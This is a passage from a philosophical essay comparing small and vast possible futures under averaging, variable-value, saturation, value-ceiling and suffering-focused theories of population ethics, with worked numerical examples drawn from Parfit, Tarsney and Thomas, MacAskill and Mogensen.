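Dividing by B does not affect the ranking, because B is the same whichever future comes about. That leaves n(w − b), the score a critical-level view gives the new lives if it sets the critical level at the background average. Someone who averages welfare over a large enough universe therefore ranks options almost exactly as someone who adds up welfare above that level. The relative sizes of the gains also converge, so the two rank gambles by expected value in almost the same way.

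How large the background population must be depends on the options. Suppose the digital lives have a welfare level of 99 and the core's lives have 100. With a critical level of 10, the Digital future ranks far higher. If the background includes only past humans, the Digital future also ranks higher on the average view when both futures end within about 104,000 years, because the core has not yet raised the overall average to 99. If they last longer, the Core future ranks higher. If the background includes all past vertebrates, the core would have to last 500 trillion years for the Core future to rank higher.

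Tarsney and Thomas apply this to protecting a future of 10^17 people, the number who would live in the Core future over a billion years. They give today's ten billion people a welfare of 1, the future people 2 and the background 0, and assume a 50% chance that a catastrophe prevents that future. They then ask how much welfare each person today should give up to cut that risk by one in a billion. On the average view, the answer is only two billionths of a unit if there is no background. With a background of 10^13 it is four millionths, and with 10^20 it is 0.02, or 2% of each person's present welfare. The critical-level view gives the same result as this last case to three significant digits.

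The background average also determines whether the core is worth having. If the background is mostly small animals that die young, its average is probably near zero and may be slightly negative, as Tarsney and Thomas suggest. The three populated futures then raise the universe's average roughly in proportion to their size. If the background is mostly advanced aliens, its average could be anything. At an alien average of 120, adding lives at 100 lowers the universe's average, so the Empty future is best, the Core future second and the Digital future worst.

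Others can also manipulate people who hold a theory that depends on the background. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, while everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans create an astronomical number of beings with welfare close to zero, such as tiny animals with bland experiences, and send the Milky Way proof that they have done so. The background average drops to about zero, so people in the Milky Way now have to act like total utilitarians, which gives them a reason to fill the galaxy even if they were content with a small core.

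### Leaving most of the universe out

Someone who wants to keep the small core's near-perfect score could count only those in the causal future, which is everything a present choice could still affect. This excludes the dead and most of the aliens, so there is no need to guess how they fared. Tarsney and Thomas reply that it is hard to recommend an act for making things better if it improves one region but makes the universe as a whole worse.

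They also show that people who average in this way can defeat one another's aims, even when they hold the same theory and have the same information. In their example, Ann creates either one person at welfare 0, who will die before Ben makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will still be alive then. Ben then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that life is in Ben's past, so he counts only the people he creates and chooses the one at 6. Ann's average is then 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to count that life, and he gets a higher average by creating three people at 5. Ann's average is then 3.5, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5, which gives an average of 3.75 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

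The restriction may not even remove the background population. Most choices hardly change how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, and Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that there will be 10^12 mammals or 10^14 vertebrates. But even 10^14 is small when the choice is whether to settle space.

### Who has defended averaging, and in what form

Philosophers discuss the average view far more often than they endorse it. Tarsney and Thomas list the ecologist Garrett Hardin, the economist John Harsanyi and Michael Pressman as defenders, and think John Stuart Mill may have been one. In the best-known argument for the view, associated with Harsanyi, someone chooses between societies with an equal chance of being any member of the one they choose, so their expected welfare is that society's average. The argument works well when the same people exist either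 way. When the number of people varies, it guarantees the chooser a place in whichever society exists, so the people whom a small core leaves out don't count. Parfit rejects using this kind of reasoning to decide how many people there should be.

Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, distinguishes six ways to average welfare. They differ in whether they sum or average across people, whether they sum or average across times, and the order of these two steps. The version used so far, which Tarsney and Thomas consider the most plausible, adds up the welfare within each life and then averages across lives.

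Another version averages the welfare of everyone alive at each moment and then sums those averages over time. This is about the best theory for a small core. If only humans and digital minds count, the Core, Settled and Digital futures add the same amount every year, however many people lived before. One person at a time would add as much, and a core that lasts two centuries is better than a Digital future that lasts one century. But if animals count too, ten billion people who share their planet with 10^13 vertebrates at welfare near zero would bring the average at any moment to only about a thousandth of their own level.

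This version, however, can require killing a happy person. Hurka imagines a world where nearly everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one man enjoys 900, on a scale where no one today exceeds 10. Killing him would raise the average at every later moment, so the theory requires it. The objection does not apply to averaging over whole lives, because the man's life still counts after he dies and killing him makes that life worse. Critics including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer have nevertheless raised it against "average utilitarianism" as if that were a single theory.

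Averaging welfare over whole lives can also imply that people must let humanity die out, even though every future child would be extremely happy. Suppose past lives contained 100,000 units of welfare each and all future ones will contain 90,000, because the climate has changed and there is no more ice or snow. Having children would then lower the average, so people would have to stop. Summing the averages of successive moments avoids this result, because an extinct humanity adds nothing to the sum.

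Hurka also asks why anyone should average across people but sum across times, when the two problems have the same form. A theory that averaged across both would imply that if someone has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and will enjoy only 900 from now on, their remaining years should not happen. It would also keep the extinction problem.

### France, Egypt and hell

Parfit uses his best-known case, "How Only France Survives", against the version that counts present and future people but not past ones. In one future, life in every country becomes well worth living and keeps improving, and the French are the best off for many centuries. In the other, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists produce just enough antidote for France. All other nations die out. The surviving French are slightly worse off than they would have been in the first future, partly because there is no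 new foreign art or technology. The average is still higher, because billions of people who would have lived a little less well than the French never exist.

The surviving French are in effect a small conscious core. Suppose that in the first future the French are 1% of ten billion people and have a welfare level of 100, while everyone else has 80. Average welfare is then 80.2. If only the French survive, with a welfare level of 99, the average rises to 99, even though the French are slightly worse off and everyone else loses the chance to have children.

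Defenders of averaging can partly answer this objection by counting past lives. If the 117 billion earlier lives are included at a welfare of 10, one century with every nation brings the average to 15.5, compared with 10.1 for a century with only France. The France-only future does not have the higher average until both futures have lasted about 4,300 centuries. If all past mammals are counted at zero, that takes nearly 30 billion centuries. The absurd verdict that the France-only future is better may never apply in practice, but the theory still implies it for a long enough future.

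The reply also makes the welfare of the long dead matter. Parfit points out that if the ancient Egyptians lived very well, having a child today is more likely to lower the average, but he thinks research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether anyone should have children. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 55 billion people were born before the year 1. If their lifetime welfare had been 100 instead of 10, the average for all past humans would be 52. A child born today with a lifetime welfare of 50 would then make the world worse instead of better, even though nothing about the child or anyone now alive had changed.

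Counting animals doesn't solve this problem for a defender of averaging. The Egyptians would hardly affect the average, because past mammals outnumber past humans by millions to one, but the decision would then depend on how well prehistoric mammals lived, which is no more relevant to it. Adding the core at 100 would lower the average only if the background average is above 100. The problem remains for a core with ordinary, moderately good lives, which could raise or lower the average depending on how well those animals lived.

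In Parfit's last case, "Hell Three", sadistic tyrants make nearly everyone's life much worse than nothing and prevent suicide. They truthfully promise that any children will suffer slightly less than their parents. If the parents' welfare is −100 and the children's would be −95, having the children raises the average, so on the average view the parents ought to have them.

Including a background population with welfare near zero changes the result, because adding a life at −95 then lowers the average. But this depends on what the background happens to be. In a universe as bad as hell overall, adding slightly milder torment would still count as an improvement. Adding a second principle is a more reliable fix. Parfit says that anyone who accepts a related averaging principle must also hold that more uncompensated suffering is always worse, without limit. But he thinks the average principle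 is unacceptable even as one part of a larger theory.

In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, Pressman (2015) disputes what he calls a near consensus that the view is absurd. He observes that seemingly every theory of population has unpalatable implications, which is a fair point against critics who accept the Repugnant Conclusion. But Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging does not escape that conclusion when the universe already has a large population. If that background population has welfare 0, adding ten trillion lives at 1 raises the average more than adding the core's ten billion at 100. If it has welfare 50, adding enough good lives at 40 is worse than adding people in torment, much like the Sadistic Conclusion on a critical-level view. A theory that adds welfare has only one of these problems, but averaging can have either, depending on how well off the background population is.

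## What it is worth when additional lives count for less

If value is a sum, the Core future has one ten-trillionth of the Settled future's value. If it is an average, the core can have nearly all of the available value or nearly none, depending on who else exists. Some philosophers have looked for a theory in between, on which the first good lives add a great deal and later ones add less and less. This kind of theory is the most promising for a small core, because the lives the core leaves out are the ones that would have added least.

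### Variable-value views

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts from the idea that an increase in population has more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from its effects on existing people. He compares this to how people will spend a lot of energy to save the last few members of an endangered species simply because there are few of them. Yew-Kwang Ng and Theodore Sider later developed their own versions, and philosophers now call these variable-value views.

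A simple version multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that levels off:

V = average welfare × f(n), with f(n) = n ÷ (n + K)

Here n is the number of people who ever live, and K is the population at which f reaches half its maximum. If everyone is at 100, the ceiling is 100. The table gives the share of that ceiling each future reaches in one century, if nobody else ever lives.

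| K | Core | Settled | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 91% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10^12 | 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10^30 | 10^-18 % | 0.00001% | almost 100% |

The theory doesn't fix K, so someone who thinks additional lives matter less and less can choose any row. If K is 10^9, the Core future is nearly as good as a populated supercluster. If K is 10^30, the Core and Settled futures compare almost exactly as they do on the total view. The Core future does better if it lasts longer, because n counts everyone who ever lives. With K at 10^12, it reaches 91% after a thousand centuries.

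Average welfare is total welfare divided by n, so the formula simplifies to total welfare ÷ (n + K). That is what the average would be if K extra people existed, all with a welfare of 0. This version of the theory is therefore the average view with an imaginary background population, and real background populations cause the same problem for both. If we count the 117 billion people born so far, at an assumed average welfare of 10, a century of the Core future raises V from 9.9 to 17 even with K at 10^9, while the Settled future raises it to almost 100. Counting past people cuts the core's share of the possible gain from 91% to about 8%.

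In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) try to determine how fast the value of extra lives falls. They assume that humanity's future will be long and prosperous, and that the world doesn't get worse when we add someone who lives very well by today's standards, such as a typical professor in a rich country, without harming anyone. Suppose that 10^16 people will live at an average welfare of 200 and the professor's welfare is 100. In the formula above, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is higher than V, so K has to be at least 10^16. With K at 10^16, a century of the Core future, taken alone, reaches a millionth of the ceiling, and slightly more than a trillion lives at welfare 1 would be better than that century.

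That is an instance of the Repugnant Conclusion, which variable-value views were designed to avoid. Spears and Stefánsson conclude, in the published version of *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests* (2024), that plausible facts about the world's population make two leading views of this kind "nearly totalist". The argument works only if future people live better than the professor. If nobody lives above 100, as in the four example futures, adding a life at 100 always helps and K can be as small as one likes.

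In *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, James Hudson had already objected that Hurka's compromise was no improvement on the total and average views. His example resembles Parfit's about the ancient Egyptians, except that the new person is a contented hermit who never meets anyone. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* extends the point to every theory that, like the average view, is not separable.

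Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, replied with a theory on which adding a happy hermit is always an improvement. Rank everyone with a good life from best-off to worst-off, count the first in full, and divide each later person's welfare by one more factor of r, a number slightly above 1:

V = u₁ + u₂ ÷ r + u₃ ÷ r² + …

If all the lives are equally good, at level k, the sum cannot exceed k ÷ (1 − 1/r). The core's share of this limit again depends on a free parameter, r. Ten billion people reach 99.995% of the limit if r exceeds 1 by a billionth, but 1% if r exceeds 1 by a trillionth.

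The drawback is that the theory gives the most weight to the best-off. In the version where the core does so well, the worst-off of the ten billion gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of the best-off. Giving the best-off person one more unit of welfare would outweigh taking 100 units from the worst-off. Sider mentions extreme results about distribution as one reason he does not endorse the theory.

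### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill, based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. On this view, an extra good experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist, whatever the population's size.

MacAskill compares two worlds of equal population. In one, a vast number of people lead very good lives, all of them different. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first world. The world of copies has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, so total, average and critical-level views all prefer it. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better. Digital minds could make this a real choice, since a civilization could find the mind that produces the most welfare per unit of energy and run it 10^38 times, which would be one way to produce the Digital future.

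He also argues from choices within a life. Most people offered an extremely long life would not choose to repeat their single best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. He thinks that if variety matters within a life, it probably matters across lives too.

The theory turns this into a number in four steps:

1. Sort experiences into types by what they are like, for example how joyful, visual or complex they are. How much welfare an experience has is not part of its type. Similar types lie close together, and all the types form a landscape.
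2. Each good experience adds intensity, in proportion to its welfare, at its own point in the landscape and at points nearby. Bad experiences do the same on a separate map.
3. A saturating function φ converts the intensity at each point into illumination. It rises with intensity but flattens out and never passes 1.
4. Add up the illumination across the landscape, then subtract the illumination from bad experiences.

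In symbols:

V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

I⁺(s) and I⁻(s) are the good and bad intensities at type s. C(s) is the most value available at that type, and μ measures how large each part of the landscape is. The total value available over the whole landscape is finite, so value has a ceiling.

The draft includes a toy model with nine types in a three-by-three grid. An experience in one of the eight outer cells spreads its welfare equally over that cell and every cell touching it, including diagonally. Experiences with almost no welfare belong to the center cell and contribute only to it. The saturating function is φ(x) = x ÷ (x + 1).

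Suppose 60 units of welfare all come from identical experiences in the middle of one side. They reach six cells with an intensity of 10 each, so their value is 6 × 10/11, or 5.5. If the same 60 units come equally from all eight outer types, their value is 7.7. Ten times as much welfare from the identical experiences has a value of only 5.9, because more copies can't raise it above 6. Varied experiences can approach a value of 9, while barely good ones can't exceed 1 however many there are, which is how the model avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

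Variety matters much less when total welfare is small. With 0.6 units of welfare instead of 60, identical experiences are worth 0.55 and varied ones 0.56. Both are close to the plain sum, because φ is almost a straight line near zero.

### Ten billion people on a very large map

A small core would probably be in this nearly linear region. Two default assumptions in MacAskill's preferred version count against such a core. One, which he calls "tiny reach", is that coming close to the best possible world should intuitively take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so each can cover only a minute part of the available value. If each covers at most a fraction τ of that value, n of them cover at most n × τ.

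If τ is 10^-24, a century of the Core future covers at most 10^-14 of what is available when the units are whole lives. MacAskill prefers to count experiences, which gives the core a larger share. At one experience per second, ten billion people have about 3 × 10^19 experiences in a century, enough to cover at most 0.003%. (Fewer minds could cover as much if each had more varied experiences.) The 0.003% figure assumes that no two experiences overlap, but people's experiences overlap a great deal.

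The other default is "soft saturation", on which value stays close to linear until similar experiences are extremely numerous. In MacAskill's example, it takes at least 10^36 replicas to get halfway to the limit for one type. The Settled future's 10^23 lives would then hardly reduce one another's value, so the core's share stays near 10^-13. The reduction would be substantial in the Digital future if its 10^38 minds were all copies of a single mind. With the toy model's φ and a halfway point of 10^36 lives, those copies are worth about as much as 10^36 lives at full value. The core's share rises from 10^-28 to 10^-26, which is still tiny. If the minds were varied, the Digital future would be worth more and the core's share would be smaller.

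A defender of the core could reject the defaults and say that saturation sets in after a few billion human lives. That would limit the advantage of the Settled future, whose people have the same kinds of experience as the core, but the rest of the landscape of possible experiences would still be unfilled. Replying to critics in *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that even a highly diverse future full of joy could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if its lives were all human-inspired. The best future would also need alien-like and other inhuman minds. For a core that consists only of people, this is a more serious problem than small numbers, because neither time nor population growth would fix it.

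### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that going from the world of copies to the varied world makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill replies that a claim about the pattern of value in the world need not be a claim about benefits to individuals. A principle that allowed only claims about benefits to individuals would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond their effect on someone's welfare.

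*The reified referent*, a 2026 essay, presses the objection with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, one of them has a foot massage and the other a wonderful meal. In the other world, both have the meal, and all the experiences are equally good. On the Saturation View the first world is better, though it is better for neither person. The essay considers the obvious reply that nobody experiences a sum of welfare either. It answers that adding up welfare counts only what people feel, whereas the Saturation View discounts a joy because of a relation that no one feels. This difference seems real to me, though averaging and concern for equality also depend on relations that people may never notice.

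Some readers doubted the intuition itself. Commenting on MacAskill's (2026) post announcing *The Saturation View*, Paolo Lammens argued that people count variety twice, because they imagine being bored in the uniform world even though its stated welfare already includes any boredom. He added that nobody can really imagine a mind that never tires of repetition. MacAskill accepts that people who lack the intuition will not find the view persuasive.

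Lammens also called it ad hoc to assume that barely good experiences fill only a small part of the landscape. They may come in more varieties than excellent ones do. The draft defends the assumption in two ways. First, it concedes that the map expresses judgments about which variety is worth having, so the repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion is a legitimate reason to draw it that way. Second, it argues that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely good form. Under the first defense, the map cannot settle how much a small core is worth, because people would have to decide that before drawing it.

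Tobias Häberli thought the draft understated how bad it is to make one person's contribution depend on strangers. A deep and happy life would add almost nothing if enough similar lives existed elsewhere. MacAskill's defense is that only similar lives interfere with each other. Aliens with very different experiences would not affect the value of the core, which is an advantage over the average view. But the 117 billion humans who have already lived are the kind of background population that could affect it, unless saturation is soft.

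An infinite universe would make this worse. One reader pointed out that if such a universe is varied enough, every type of experience already occurs infinitely often, so the whole landscape is full. The draft concedes that our universe may be like this. It suggests measuring intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals, so that one more good life still makes an infinitesimal improvement. The Digital future's advantage over the Core future would then matter only if the two were otherwise equal.

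MacAskill regards bad experiences as the strongest argument against his view. If suffering also saturates, then once enough of it exists, adding an enormous amount of similar suffering along with one barely good life can count as an improvement, a problem he calls "cheap suffering". He argues that any theory with a limit on how bad things can get has a similar problem under uncertainty, and that under soft saturation the problem arises only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. Another commenter, JKM, saw no reason to care whether tortures are varied. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about that and says the theory could treat all bad experiences as one type.

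### Why put a ceiling on value

Ceilings are meant to deal with both the Repugnant Conclusion and fanaticism, the willingness to give up a guaranteed good for a tiny chance of a vast one. The total view can require such a trade.

If total value has a ceiling and a failed gamble leads to the Empty future, a certain Core future is better than any gamble whose chance of success is below the core's share of the ceiling. Under the variable-value formula, it is better than any gamble with less than a 91% chance of success if K is 10^9, and any with less than a 1% chance if K is 10^12.

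The draft describes a chain of trades that can make fanaticism look reasonable. Someone swaps a certain good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare, then keeps accepting another factor of ten for another 0.1% cut in the chance. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in 10^22. Starting from the Core future with K at 10^9, and with the extra welfare coming from extra lives at 100, someone would accept the first two trades and refuse the third, because too little value would be left to gain. On the Saturation View, the reason to stop there is that the extra welfare could only come from near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance, so the view gives a reason for stopping as well as a number.

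### A ceiling on everything, or only on our part

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that it matters a great deal what the ceiling applies to. The more natural choice is the value of the whole universe. Suppose aliens have B excellent lives, our civilization adds n more, and value is a function f of all of them. With the same f as before, our contribution is:

f(B + n) − f(B) = nK ÷ ((B + K)(B + n + K))

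If B is much larger than n, our contribution is almost proportional to n, for the same reason as with averaging. The curve flattens out, but our lives cover too short a stretch of it for its slope to change much. With 10^47 alien lives in the background and a billion years of each future, the Core future again contributes about 10^-28 of what the Digital future would. A universe-wide ceiling therefore barely raises the Core future's value relative to the Digital future's if the universe is as populous as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect.

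The alternative is a ceiling on the difference that our civilization makes. Other populations then don't affect the calculation, and a core can get close to the ceiling if the ceiling is low enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill test such views on "common-sense utopia", the safe future from their gamble against extinction. In it, a hundred billion free and happy people live in one solar system with many cultures to choose from, science advances safely, and animals and artificial beings suffer very little. Many people would say that such a future is about as good as anyone could ask for.

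The Core future has a tenth of that population. If the futures last equally long, we can treat K as a population size and set it so that common-sense utopia reaches a chosen share of the ceiling. The formula then gives the Core future's share.

| Common-sense utopia | K | Core future, 10 billion people | Core of one million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10^11 | 9% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 2.5 × 10^10 | 29% | 0.004% |
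| 90% | 1.1 × 10^10 | 47% | 0.009% |

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. Even if common-sense utopia is at 90% of the ceiling on value, the Core future falls just short of that threshold, and a core of a million people falls far short. To reach the threshold, a defender of the core has to set the ceiling with the core in mind.

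Difference-making views also conflict with stochastic dominance, a very weak principle about risk. It requires preferring one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose aliens have either no good lives or 10 billion, with equal probability. Policy A adds 10 billion good lives either way, so the universe ends up with 10 or 20 billion. Policy B adds 21 billion if aliens have no good lives and 1 billion if they have 10 billion, so the universe ends up with 21 or 11 billion. B offers better prospects for the universe. But if the ceiling applies only to what we add, and K is 10 billion, A has an expected value of 0.5 and B only 0.38. The view therefore favors A, because the value it assigns to the lives we add doesn't depend on how many others exist.

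### Good and bad lives under separate ceilings

So far every life has been good. A civilization with 10^23 people would probably include some terrible lives, and a difference-making view needs a rule for them. One option is to cap the good and the bad separately and then subtract. With G good lives at 100 and H bad lives at −100:

V = f(G) − f(H)

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the more natural option, and it counts heavily against large populations. They imagine a civilization around every star within reach, whose bad things add up to one star system's worth. If one star system's worth of good things reaches halfway to the upper limit, the same amount of bad things reaches halfway to the lower one. The civilization then loses half of its value because of a flaw that almost none of its members would ever encounter.

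If K is 10^11, common-sense utopia scores 0.5 and a Core future with no bad lives scores 0.09. The Settled future scores almost 1 before terrible lives are counted, but it falls below the Core future if more than about 10^12 of its lives, or one in a hundred billion, are terrible. The Digital future would fall below the Core future if one life in 10^26 were terrible. A small, well-run core could plausibly have fewer terrible lives than either.

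But the Core future can score higher than the Settled future even when both have the same share of terrible lives. If one life in ten is terrible, the Core future scores 0.07 and the Settled future scores about 9 × 10^-12, because the Settled future's good and bad lives have both reached their ceilings and nearly cancel out. Repeating the same society around ten trillion stars removes almost all of its value. Anyone who thinks the society was worth having around one star should find that hard to accept, so separate ceilings are a poor reason to prefer a small core. If bad lives have no ceiling, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, the Settled future is far worse than the Empty one.

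The other option is to subtract the bad from the good and then apply the ceiling to what remains. If one life in ten is terrible, the Settled future then scores almost 1 and the Core future scores 0.07. This makes a very good future much easier to reach, but it has an odd consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call "scale tipping". If a million galaxies of good exactly balance a million galaxies of bad, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes the whole future count as mostly great. Without that star, it would be no better than extinction. If bad outcomes have no lower limit, such a view may also favor extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one.

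Someone unsure whether value has a ceiling could average each future's scores across the different theories. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on every theory, while common-sense utopia scores 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. For someone equally confident in each view, utopia averages about 0.53, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this method because of how it would have handled a discovery in the 1920s. Astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, which made the best feasible future vastly better on the unbounded view. Keeping that future's score at 1 would have shrunk the unbounded view's scores for everything of familiar size by the same factor,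 and the view would have lost nearly all its influence on ordinary choices just because more was at stake. The methods they find more plausible give the unbounded view more weight than the bounded ones in choices between futures better than extinction, and the core is worth least on that view.

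## What it is worth when suffering has priority

Every life in the four futures has a net score of 100, which could describe a placid life or one with great joys and some serious pain. Suffering-focused views give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, or absolute priority over it, so anyone who holds one needs to know how much of each a life contains. Suppose each life contains 110 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. Nothing changes on the total view, because 110 − 10 is still 100.

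### Giving suffering extra weight

The mildest of these views adds everything up but multiplies suffering by a weight, k, greater than 1. Each life in the example is then worth:

110 − 10k

| Weight on suffering (k) | Value of each life | Empty | Core | Settled | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 10^12 | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 9 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^39 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
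| 12 | −10 | 0 | −10^11 | −10^24 | −10^39 |

When k is below 11, the futures keep the order they have on the total view, and the Core future has 10^-28 of the Digital future's value. When k is above 11, every life counts as a loss, so the Empty future is best, the Core future is slightly bad, and the Digital future is 10^28 times worse than the Core future. If lives everywhere contain the same mix of happiness and suffering, the Core future does not rank first at any weight.

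If people in the core had a better mix, with 105 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, each life would still score 100 before weighting, but its weighted value would stay positive until k reached 21. Anyone who sets k between 11 and 21 should then rank the Core future above both the Empty and the Digital ones. Ten billion people with the machinery of a whole supercluster to look after them might well suffer less than people in a more populated one, but that is a guess about how societies would work, and the weighting is not evidence for it.

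In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that k means anything, because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. If the units measure moral importance, a unit of one matters as much as a unit of the other, so k has to be 1. If they measure how much something contributes to a person's own well-being, k can be higher than 1, but some trades that benefit everyone then count as bad. Ord imagines that all people want to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness. With k above 2, the trade makes the outcome worse even though everybody gains. The Core future has the same problem when k is 12, because ten billion people have excellent lives by their own measure and their existence still makes the world worse.

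One way to avoid this is to apply the weight only between people. Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired these views, objected especially to outweighing "one man's pain by another man's pleasure". Each person's happiness could offset their own suffering equally, and only lives that are bad on the whole would get extra weight. If one life in a million is at −100 and the rest are at 100, the Core future is then better than the Empty one for any weight below 999,999. The Digital future is also better than the Empty one for those weights, and it is 10^28 times as good as the Core, so this version gives no reason to keep the core small.

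### When only suffering counts

Strict negative utilitarianism ignores happiness. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen 2023) defines it as the view that one outcome is worse than another if it contains a larger sum of ill-being. With 10 units of suffering in each life, the Core future scores −10^11, a core of a million people −10^7, and the Empty future zero. Giving everyone ten times as much happiness would change none of these figures, so every additional person who suffers at all makes the outcome worse.

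Ord's first objection is that a strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent a loss of happiness that causes no suffering. He imagines a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly all their happiness and be left with muzak and potatoes, Parfit's image of a life barely worth living. The obvious amendment is to let happiness break ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Ord then imagines that someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. The pain is tiny, and the pleasure of smelling the rose already outweighs it for that person. But if happiness only breaks ties, it would still be right to reduce everybody to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick.

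Strict negative utilitarianism doesn't quite imply that human extinction would be good. Mogensen notes that animals would survive and keep suffering, and Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, adds that humans might one day reduce suffering among wild animals or elsewhere in the universe. In the four example futures, this reason for keeping people largely disappears, because unfeeling machines with the same technology run the Empty future too and could reduce that suffering themselves.

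Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this, noting that Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist call themselves members of the negative utilitarian family and that J. W. N. Watkins called himself "sort of" a negative utilitarian. But members of that family don't necessarily hold the strict version, and Knutsson counts Arrhenius and Bykvist among those who have argued against it. Mogensen thinks few contemporary philosophers take the strict theory seriously, but he finds something compelling in Popper's central idea that suffering calls for a response in a way that a mere lack of pleasure doesn't.

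### Suffering too bad to outweigh

On a threshold view, happiness can outweigh a headache or a bereavement, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain depth. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, states the view for whole lives. A life could contain torture so severe that adding even one such life makes the outcome worse, however many good lives are added with it.

The ranking now depends on how many lives fall below the threshold, and no longer on the 10 units of ordinary suffering per life. If one life in a million falls below it, the Core future has 10^4 such lives a century, the Settled future 10^17 and the Digital future 10^32. The Empty future is therefore best, and the Core future comes second, ahead of the two large ones.

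This looks like a view that only someone already preoccupied with suffering would hold, but Mogensen derives it from milder-looking premises. Three are structural. Any two populations are comparable, "at least as good as" is transitive, and the ranking is separable, so unaffected people make no difference to it. The other two are about value:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that fall only just short of being worth living.
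- Enough lives that fall only just short of being worth living can outweigh any number of good lives.

Mogensen's proof first shows that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life is at least as good as some number j of slightly bad lives. By separability, two tortured lives are then at least as good as one tortured life plus j slightly bad ones, which are at least as good as 2j slightly bad ones. Repeating this shows that ten billion tortured lives are at least as good as ten billion times j slightly bad lives, which contradicts the first premise. The second step uses the second premise, that adding some number of slightly bad lives to all the good lives in the Core future would make the total worse than nothing. One tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so the good lives plus one tortured life are also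 worse than nothing.

Mogensen does not claim that anyone should accept this conclusion. Some people find support for it in Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Mogensen thinks readers sympathize with the citizens who walk away, even though leaving doesn't help the child, because the city is using her. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that rescuing her would destroy Omelas.

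One way to resist the argument is to deny that all populations are comparable. The first step then fails, but it still follows that good lives accompanied by ten billion tortured ones are worse than nothing. If one life in a million is tortured, the Core future would take 100 million years to produce ten billion tortured lives, and the Digital future would take less than a trillionth of a second. Until the Core future reaches that number, the argument no longer shows that it is worse than the Empty one. But Mogensen adds in a footnote that, on the remaining premises, good lives accompanied by even one tortured life are still not better than nothing.

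Rejecting the first premise means accepting that ten billion people in torment can be better than a huge population whose lives are almost worth living. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and the total view implies it. If each life in torment has a value of −100 and each of the other lives −1, the larger population is worse once it exceeds a trillion people.

The last option is to reject the second premise and hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism implies this. It gives each life one score for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial goods, which matters only when the first is tied or nearly tied. Mogensen suggests that the best human lives might then outweigh those of any number of chickens raised for meat, if the chickens' lives are only slightly bad. A core of people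 could therefore be worth having alongside any number of mildly unhappy animals. But torture presumably lowers the first score too, and the theory adds those scores across lives. Ten thousand tortured lives among ten billion excellent ones would reduce the total very little, and the Digital future would again be 10^28 times as good as the Core.

Ord argues against the threshold by imagining a series of pains from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next one down, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. A defender of the threshold has to put a break somewhere, for example by holding that one pain is infinitely worse than another that is only slightly weaker. Ord finds such a break very unintuitive, but less so than the implications of the stricter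 views.

How the Core future ranks depends heavily on where the break is set. Mogensen observes that a defender could set it at a depth of suffering so extreme that nobody may ever reach it. The Core future would then have no tortured lives and could rank above the Empty one. The absence of such lives would be harder to guarantee if the core's members had a larger capacity for pain.

### Happiness as the absence of need

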